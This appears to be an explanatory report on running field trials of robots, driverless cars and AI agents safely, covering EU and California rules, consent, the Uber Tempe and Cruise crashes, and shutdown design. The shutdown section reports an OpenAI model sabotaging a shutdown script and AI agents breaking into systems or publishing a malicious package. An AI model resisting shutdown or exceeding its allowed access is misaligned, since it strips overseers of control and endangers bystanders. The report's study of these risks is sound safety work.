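AI systems also change between stages. A drug in phase 3 is normally the same compound as in phase 1, but a robot's software may change every week. The start-up can reduce this problem by freezing the software during each stage and updating it only between stages. If an update can't wait, such as a fix for a security hole, the stage should end early. The plan should list in advance which changes send the robot back to an earlier stage, because the engineers will be tempted to call every change minor.

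Finally, unlike patients, who differ from one another, robots of the same model run the same software, so a hundred of them may all fail on the first icy morning of winter. Running a hundred robots for an hour is therefore more dangerous than running one robot for a hundred hours, even though the total operating time is the same.

### The European Union's conditions

The EU's AI Act regulates some field trials directly. Its research exemption, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 60 sets conditions for such testing of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, extended Article 60 to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical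 devices.

The same law added *Article 60a* for products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. It lets each member state allow such trials after adopting a framework for them and notifying the European Commission. A delivery robot is probably machinery, so if it counts as high-risk, Article 60a is the relevant article for its developer.

Article 60 sets out the conditions, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it in *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*. Article 60a contains most of the same conditions.

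| Condition | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer submits it to the national authority | The developer and the authority agree on it |
| Approval | Required, but 30 days' silence counts as approval unless national law rules this out | Through the agreed plan and the national framework |
| Registration | In the EU's database, with exceptions for some sensitive uses | No requirement carried over |
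| Time limit | No longer than necessary, and at most six months, plus six more with notice and reasons | Same |
| Consent | Informed consent from participants, with an exception for some police tests | Same |
| Oversight | Qualified people with the training and authority to do the job | Same |
| Reversibility | People can reverse and disregard the system's decisions | No requirement carried over |
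| Serious incident | Report it, and reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the test | Same |

Article 60a leaves out the reversibility condition, possibly because nobody can reverse a collision. The condition makes sense for a program that ranks job applicants, because an employer can put a rejected applicant back on the list.

The authority can inspect a trial without warning. Under Article 76, it can suspend or end the trial, or order changes, after a serious incident or if it has other grounds to think that the developer isn't meeting the conditions. It has to give reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the decision. The amendment extends Article 76 to trials under Article 60a, but the amended Article 2(2) does not list Article 76 among the provisions that apply to Section B products, so a developer might try to dispute a suspension.

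Most of this applies now. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 60, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76* gives the same date for the authority's powers. Article 61, on consent, also applies from the Act's general start date. Article 60a is law too, but it has no practical effect in a country until that country adopts a framework.

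The 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A developer can therefore run a trial now to check its system against requirements that do not yet bind it. The amendment also postponed most of Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so the developer has to work with a definition that does not yet formally apply.

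These rules leave gaps in the protection of bystanders. The time limit does not cap bystanders' exposure, since a developer could put one robot or a thousand on the streets for the same six months. The Act also does not require trials to run in stages. An authority could still insist on stages, because the plan must describe the trial's geographical, population and temporal scope, but it would have to read the plan within 30 days.

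The European Union defines a "serious incident" by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The robot could repeatedly drive at people without causing one, so a developer's own stopping rules need to be much stricter. Article 60 also covers only high-risk systems. A trial of a general chatbot would usually fall outside it, and a test of how well an agent can hack probably would too.

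### California's permits

California requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to get a separate permit for each stage: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, approved on 28 April, that updated the requirements for cars and opened the state to heavy driverless trucks.

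According to Automotive Fleet, cars must cover 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases, and heavy trucks must cover 500,000. A truck maker may drive many of these miles elsewhere, but FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that 100,000 have to be in California. This requirement is sensible because earlier miles may not resemble later ones. For example, a truck that has only driven in Texas has had little practice with Californian traffic.

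The mileage figures are minimums, and fairly low ones as evidence of safety. A car that has just qualified for driverless testing may have covered about 3% of the 1.6 million crash-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The miles show that the developer has some experience, but most of the argument for removing the driver has to come from the developer's safety case.

A minimum mileage requirement also doesn't stop a developer from testing too much too soon, since it can reach 50,000 miles faster by putting more cars on the road. But the DMV can restrict a company's fleet, hours and routes according to the risk, as Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026) reports. Companies must also report system failures, unplanned stops and hard braking every month, so the regulator can spot problems before there is a crash.

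The DMV can revoke a permit if testing poses an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, but Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define the phrase. This lets the DMV respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But because the permit does not specify when to stop testing, a developer has to write its own stopping rules.

Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued in August to have California's new rules repealed, and that days later the state issued its first permits for testing driverless trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. FreightWaves reports that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive frameworks, so people there depend more on the developer's own plan.

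### Asking participants

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what a developer must tell participants in Europe before they agree: the purpose and conditions of the test, how long they will take part, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can refuse, and can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. The developer must record their consent with a date and give them a copy, along with the test's registration number and a contact.

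The list includes the "possible inconvenience" of taking part but not the possible injury. The Act's definition of informed consent is wider and covers everything relevant to the person's decision, which surely includes the chance of getting hurt. A developer should explain that chance in plain words. A participant learns very little from hearing that the robot is experimental. She could make a real choice if she were told, "It has run for 3,000 hours without driving at anyone, so it could still do so as often as once every 1,000 hours." The developer should also tell her what it hasn't tested.

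A participant's right to leave a trial has to work in practice. A passenger in a test car cannot leave at forty miles an hour, so she needs a way to make the car pull over. Users of a test chatbot can leave more easily, but a father who asks it about paracetamol for his toddler is consenting to a risk that falls on the child. The developer can keep the chatbot from giving doses for children until a later stage, since a better consent form would not fix this problem.

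### What can stand in for a bystander's consent

The start-up can't get signed consent from everybody who might walk past its robot. Even if it could ask them all, a single refusal would end the trial, and it is hard to justify giving one resident a veto over something the rest of the street wants. But it is just as hard to justify putting her at risk because asking her is inconvenient.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel offers a middle position. He treats introducing a technology that people have little experience with as an experiment on society. He derives sixteen conditions for such experiments from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Several of the conditions, such as containing and monitoring the risks, scaling up deliberately, and being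 willing to stop, describe a staged trial. The first is that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, so a developer that could learn the same thing by testing in its own yard should test there instead.

Where individual consent is impractical, four of his conditions serve much of the same purpose. The people exposed should know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body should approve it, they should be able to influence how it runs and when it stops, and they should be able to withdraw. For the robot, this could mean notices on every lamp post with a phone number, a vote by the town council, and a residents' meeting that can lower the robot's speed limit or change its route. Withdrawal is the hardest to arrange, because a resident who wants to avoid the robot should not have to stay indoors. The start-up might publish the robot's hours and keep one side of each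 street free of it.

The supermarket's notice in Mr Osei's case met only part of this, because nobody had asked the residents whether they wanted the robot there.

When a council approves a trial, the majority can vote to put a minority at risk. If the robot fails to detect wheelchairs, a vote of nine to two does not protect the one wheelchair user on the route. Van de Poel's conditions of justice address this by requiring special protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. The start-up should therefore talk to the wheelchair user before it talks to the council, and keep the robot off her street until it can detect her.

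These substitutes suit a robot, which has a route and neighbours, but not an AI agent on the open internet. Hugging Face could not have gone to a meeting about OpenAI's test, because nobody knew that its servers would be involved, and no council represents everyone with a computer online. A developer that can't identify the bystanders can't inform them or let them object. It can instead confine the agent to systems whose owners have agreed to the test. If it can't do that reliably, it should keep the agent offline, because it has no good substitute for the bystanders' consent.

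## Supervising a trial and the fatal Tempe crash of 2018

Even in a small trial, a developer usually relies on a safety operator to make up for faults that nobody has found yet. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an operator failed to do this, and Elaine Herzberg died.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

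### The last six seconds

Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit, with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central median, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
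|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
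| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without determining that she was walking into the car's lane.

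Uber had foreseen the danger of jaywalkers and left operators to deal with it. It trained them with motorised dummies that crossed a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

### What Uber's choices took away

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then delayed braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real or let the operator take over, without telling the operator that the delay had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

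Uber used the hold to keep false alarms from making the car swerve or brake violently. This is a fair concern, because a car that stops without cause can get hit from behind. Another vehicle had rear-ended a test car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded in the previous 18 months. But the design also removed the car's own last means of protecting anyone in front of it.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the hold. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the hold began. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not quite have stopped in time, but it would have been going far more slowly. If Uber had removed the hold but kept the limits on braking, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35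 mph instead of 39.

Uber later removed the hold, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The Volvo also had a factory system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Switching the Volvo system off removed a backup that did not depend on Uber's software. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation,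 staged the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either missed it or slowed significantly. Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed road tests nine months later, and it could have done so before the crash.

Uber had also reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode along and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, gave both jobs to the operator in the driver's seat, and said that this allowed it to run more test cars. There was no longer a second person who might notice a hazard, and the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away only about a ninth of the time. The real benefit of the second employee was smaller because that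 person had a laptop to look at, but having a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder for an operator to watch television on the job.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Footage from the inward-facing camera shows that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact, and she did not look at the road from six seconds until about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but it had logged no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

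Her supervisors could have seen this on earlier trips, but they rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anybody had watched hers. Uber made occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 and caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because it checked so rarely, Uber should have expected that it had missed others.

### What the NTSB concluded

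The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against their growing complacency. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's driverless-car division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.

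The NTSB also counted Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor. She was breaking Arizona law, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her perception and judgment. Investigators could not tell whether she had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake. There were signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Herzberg's mistake does little to excuse Uber, because Uber trained its operators to expect such mistakes. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on the road.

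The last contributing factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Developers that kept an operator in the car did not have to submit an application or safety plan. The governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but as of November 2019, other developers could still test as Uber had.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was not an accident, because everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. Uber's dummies and its 18 rule-breakers predate the crash and give his claim some support, though it is easier to make in hindsight.

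The NTSB can only recommend changes. Its later page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows when the agency closed two of its recommendations, and *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which it updated in April 2026, lists those still open.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment for road tests, and evaluate it | Open, response unacceptable |
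| Arizona | Require a plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit | Open, awaiting a response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to do the same | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a formal system for managing safety | Closed April 2024, after another developer had acquired the division |

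NHTSA (2020) replied that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a reason not to grade the reports yet, but a poor reason not to require them. Even without an agreed measure of how well the car drives, a regulator can ask how a company will know if its operator is watching television. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted a report, while 62 held testing permits in California. NHTSA was free to refuse because, as the Eno Center for Transportation explains, the federal transport department must answer NTSB recommendations in writing but does not have to follow them.

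### Why only the operator faced charges

The chief prosecutor of Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, withdrew because his office had worked with Uber, according to the Phoenix New Times. Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, took over the decision on charges. In March 2019, she told Maricopa County she had concluded there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She recommended that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further, as Shepardson and Somerville (2019) reported in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*.

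In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial court decided whether Uber had been negligent or tested the evidence about the phone.

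In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through a gross departure from reasonable care. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if nobody is hurt. Vasquez could in principle have committed endangerment on any night when she watched her phone instead of the road.

The NTSB and the prosecutors reached different results partly because they had different jobs. The NTSB looks for factors whose removal would make another crash less likely. It does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so it can name an operator, a company, a pedestrian and a state as contributors without deciding how guilty each is. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a defined crime.

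The NTSB saw the removal of the second operator as the loss of a layer of protection, but to a prosecutor it was a lawful staffing decision in a state that let companies test with nobody in the car. Engineers, managers and supervisors also shared responsibility for Uber's failings, and most of them could give a sensible reason for their part, while Vasquez had been filmed breaking a rule she knew. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

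The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be too lenient, because she set up a television show before driving off, but complacency helps explain why she thought watching it was safe. Uber was still at fault for failing to plan for operators like her, even though she was guilty. Whether people too readily blame the person closest to the machine is a separate question.

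### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the decline in people's performance when they monitor an automated system less closely than they should. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a prototype can make its operator less reliable. If the delivery robot fails once in 1,000 hours, somebody who walks behind it full time will see one or two failures a year. In a staged trial, the operator therefore offers the least protection in the later stages, when exposure is greatest.

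Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a serious failure are compatible with a serious failure rate as high as one in 24, but few people would feel in much danger after so many uneventful trips.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how attention fades in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer jump around a blank clock face and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

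In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, whose work the NTSB cites, had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing, a gap that appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults.

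Taking back control is also slow. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Vasquez had about one second to react after she looked up, and a fifth of a second after the alarm.

Trained operators who keep their hands over the wheel, as Uber required, should respond faster than ordinary drivers who are in no hurry. Neither laboratory monitoring task put anybody in danger, and danger might have kept people more alert. Vasquez's behaviour also does not fit the decline in attention over time that Mackworth found, because the show was already playing when the car left the garage. A habit formed on earlier trips is a likelier explanation than tiredness.

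### Making the operator a real protection

Uber changed much of its testing before returning to the road in December 2018.

| | Before the crash | After December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
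| Factory emergency braking | Off | On |

Shorter shifts are sensible but would not have saved Herzberg, since Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes and had had seven hours available to sleep. Going by Mackworth's results, two hours is still a long time to work without a break. A developer with two operators could have them swap jobs every half hour.

More training would probably not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because training teaches operators how to respond to a hazard they see but cannot keep them watching for something that hardly ever happens. Vasquez, the safety operator, had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalkers, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months before the crash.

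Reducing the workload would have helped more. In the simulator experiment, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The person responsible for stopping the prototype should therefore not also take notes, answer messages or talk to passengers.

The strongest case is for monitoring the operator during the trial, which would very likely have caught Vasquez weeks earlier. But a system like Uber's new camera, which responded when the operator looked away for several seconds, might have missed 16 of Vasquez's 23 glances in the last three minutes, because only seven lasted three seconds or more. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require ordinary cars with partial automation to have monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Test cars need this at least as much, because their software is less proven.

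The operator also needs enough time to act. An operator who takes two seconds to start braking hard needs about 200 feet to stop from 44 mph, but under 100 feet from 25 mph. Uber's alarm sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. A developer should work out the shortest warning its operator will get, then lower the speed until that warning is long enough. If no practical speed is low enough, the prototype has to be able to stop by itself.

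The start-up can also test the operator, just as it tests the brakes. It could make its robot fake faults in places where this endangers nobody, and record whether Dana reacts in time. The fake faults must resemble real ones and come at times she can't predict. If she catches 60 in a row, the start-up can use the rule of three to estimate that her miss rate is no more than about 5%, and include that figure in its safety case. The tests would also give her a reason to keep watching.

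### Practice in 2025 and 2026

California still requires a safety driver in the first stage of testing. Partly in response to the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance asking developers to put a second person in the front of any car tested above 25 mph or give a single operator extra training. By late 2019, every developer testing there used two people. No federal rule requires developers to manage the risks of their road tests, according to the NTSB's 2026 page. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes states taking varied approaches with limited guidance from NHTSA.

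Companies also place operators differently. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. This arrangement may be enough if the car blocks a junction, but it is much less useful if somebody steps into the road. In May 2025, just after Aurora started running trucks in Texas with nobody on board, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora said the truck could drive safely without the observer. An observer who believes this has little reason to stay alert, so Aurora should not count on one as a safeguard.

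NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Tesla reported three crashes in Austin in July 2025 but withheld its descriptions of them, so the public cannot tell whether the employee on board intervened or could have. The federal reports also omit the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate or compare cars with and without operators.

Even complete crash records can omit the main danger. Uber's test car hit something in only two of the 37 incidents the company recorded before Tempe. In one, it struck a bent post in a cycle lane, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A regulator would not have learned from either crash that the software could not predict a jaywalker's path or that operators were looking at their phones. A regulator would learn more from how often operators look away and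 how quickly they respond to staged failures, and developers could report both before anybody was hurt.

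## Shutting the system down, informing those affected and restarting

An operator who sees a prototype fail needs a way to stop it, but stopping it can also cause harm. Dana pressed the stop button promptly, and Mr Osei broke his wrist because the robot stopped. A developer therefore has to plan what happens after someone presses the button, including whom to tell and when the trial may resume.

### What it takes to stop a prototype

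A working shutdown has five parts. A person or a monitoring program has to notice the failure. Somebody needs the authority to stop the system, and a control that doesn't depend on the system to work. The system then has to enter a safe state, in which it does no further harm, and the developer has to undo any effects that have already spread. One missing part can make the others useless, so the developer should test all of them before the trial.

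The developer can test whether the people monitoring the system notice failures by staging some without warning them. For an agent, a harmless script could try to contact a forbidden address while someone records whether the alarm sounds and how long it takes. Keeping a log is not enough, since Anthropic had transcripts of its model's January break-in but did not discover the break-in until August.

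The developer should run drills to check whether staff will use their authority to stop the system. It can send a staged alert to the engineer on duty at three on a Sunday morning and see whether she stops the run or rings her manager first. She is more likely to hesitate when stopping would disrupt something the company cares about, so at least one drill should involve that kind of disruption.

The shutdown control should not depend on the software that has failed. A robot needs a switch that cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit. For an agent, staff should be able to cut its network connection and cancel its logins from a machine the agent can't reach. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. The model may only have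 learned in training to finish its tasks no matter what got in the way, but the script still failed. The developer should test the control by deliberately crashing the prototype's software before using it, and should ask a red team to try to disable the control. The test should include stopping as many agents as the trial will involve.

Whether a system can stop safely depends on where it is and what it is doing. The start-up should stop its robot on a kerb, on a cycle path and halfway across a road, and check who is in danger each time. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither. The developer can test for this by halting the agent at random points in copies of the databases and checking for missing records.

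To undo the damage, a developer needs a list of everything the prototype has changed or sent, stored where the prototype cannot edit it. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had already published. The developer can rehearse the cleanup by releasing a harmless marked file on a practice network, waiting an hour, and timing how long staff take to find every copy. Nobody can recall stolen data once strangers have copied it, so the developer has to rely on preventing the leak.

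### Stopping before the harm

A shutdown prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm

Suppose an agent makes 100 outside requests a minute. If a person stops it after 20 minutes, it will have made 2,000 requests. If an automatic cut-off stops it after five seconds, it will have made about eight.

Whether the cut-off or the person is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. If it needs 500 attempts to guess a password, it succeeds after five minutes, so the cut-off is in time but the person is far too late. If its first request posts a stolen login on a public website, the harm is done in under a second and both are too late. The only protection against that kind of harm is to check each request before it is sent.

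A developer that can't respond faster can slow the system down instead. At one request a minute, the agent makes only 20 requests before the person acts, and needs more than eight hours to guess the password. Driving a test car at 25 mph also gives people more time to respond.

OpenAI's current procedure is slow by this standard, though much faster than its previous one. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert is serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, the agent in the example could make 6,000 requests. OpenAI relies on network isolation to stop those requests from reaching anyone, so the alert matters most when the isolation has failed.

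### The cost of false alarms

Staff could pause a run first and investigate afterwards. The usual objection is that most alarms are false. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 235 false alarms for every real one, and an engineer who has dismissed 200 false alarms is likely to dismiss the next alarm too.

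A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. OpenAI runs low-compute detectors on all the text the model generates and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more compute. If the second check let through one false alarm in fifty, people would see about five false alarms for each real one, which is few enough for them to take alarms seriously. The second check will also miss some real break-ins, so the developer has to measure how often that happens.

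OpenAI estimates that this monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20%. By comparison, pausing a run for half an hour once a day because of a false alarm would reduce its running time by about 2%. Pausing before investigating therefore looks practical for a single agent or a small test. It may not be practical for a huge training run that takes hours to restart, but the developer can instead cut that run's outside connections while people investigate.

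False alarms are more dangerous in machines that move, which is why Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking. A vehicle's developer has to find a response that is safe even when the alarm is wrong, such as slowing down before stopping, rather than just making the alarm more sensitive.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned mostly by General Motors, was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in 2023, so its cars were no longer strictly prototypes. On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

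The car then moved off again because the software had misread the collision as a side impact, and its normal response to a side impact was to pull over and clear the lane. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not keep track of her.

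Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here it was dangerous, because the car had lost track of a person it had just hit. In that situation, a car should stay where it is until a human has looked at the camera images, even if this blocks the street. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

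Cruise's staff met regulators the day after the crash. By then more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The staff did not mention the dragging. They meant to let regulators see it in a video of the crash, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. The California DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA.

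On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The state's public utilities commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

Cruise later paid the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for what Cruise had failed to tell the authorities, not for the dragging itself. They totaled about $2.1 million, much less than it cost Cruise to take its driverless cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

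### Legal duties to be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can spot anomalies and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that stops a robot in the middle of a cycle path would not meet this requirement. But Article 14 sets no time limit and does not require the developer to undo anything the system has done. The 2026 amendment postponed this requirement, along with others.

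Even once it applies, the EU's AI Act probably won't bind the maker of a delivery robot directly, because most of the Act covers machinery only through that sector's own safety laws. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires that a person supervising an autonomous mobile machine be able to stop it remotely and move it to a safe position.

In 2024, California nearly adopted SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. The ability had to cover training and every copy under the developer's control, so the requirement would have applied to prototypes. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that OpenAI,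 Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and that opponents called its requirements technically infeasible. That objection is weak for a prototype running on the developer's own computers. It is fair for a model that strangers have downloaded, but the final bill did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in September 2026 he ordered a study of the same idea, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting report, published in November, recommends requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a separate power that would let state officials order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system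 that has gone wrong.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

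The demonstration would help bystanders more than the emergency order would. Most harm in a field test is far from catastrophic, and officials could hardly gather compelling evidence within 20 minutes, let alone five seconds. A state order is useful against a developer that knows about a continuing danger and won't act.

None of this was law in early December 2026. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's existing frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law does not give the state the power to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that lawmakers had drafted new bills and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. After a brief first meeting on 7 December, the new legislature was due to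 recess until 4 January.

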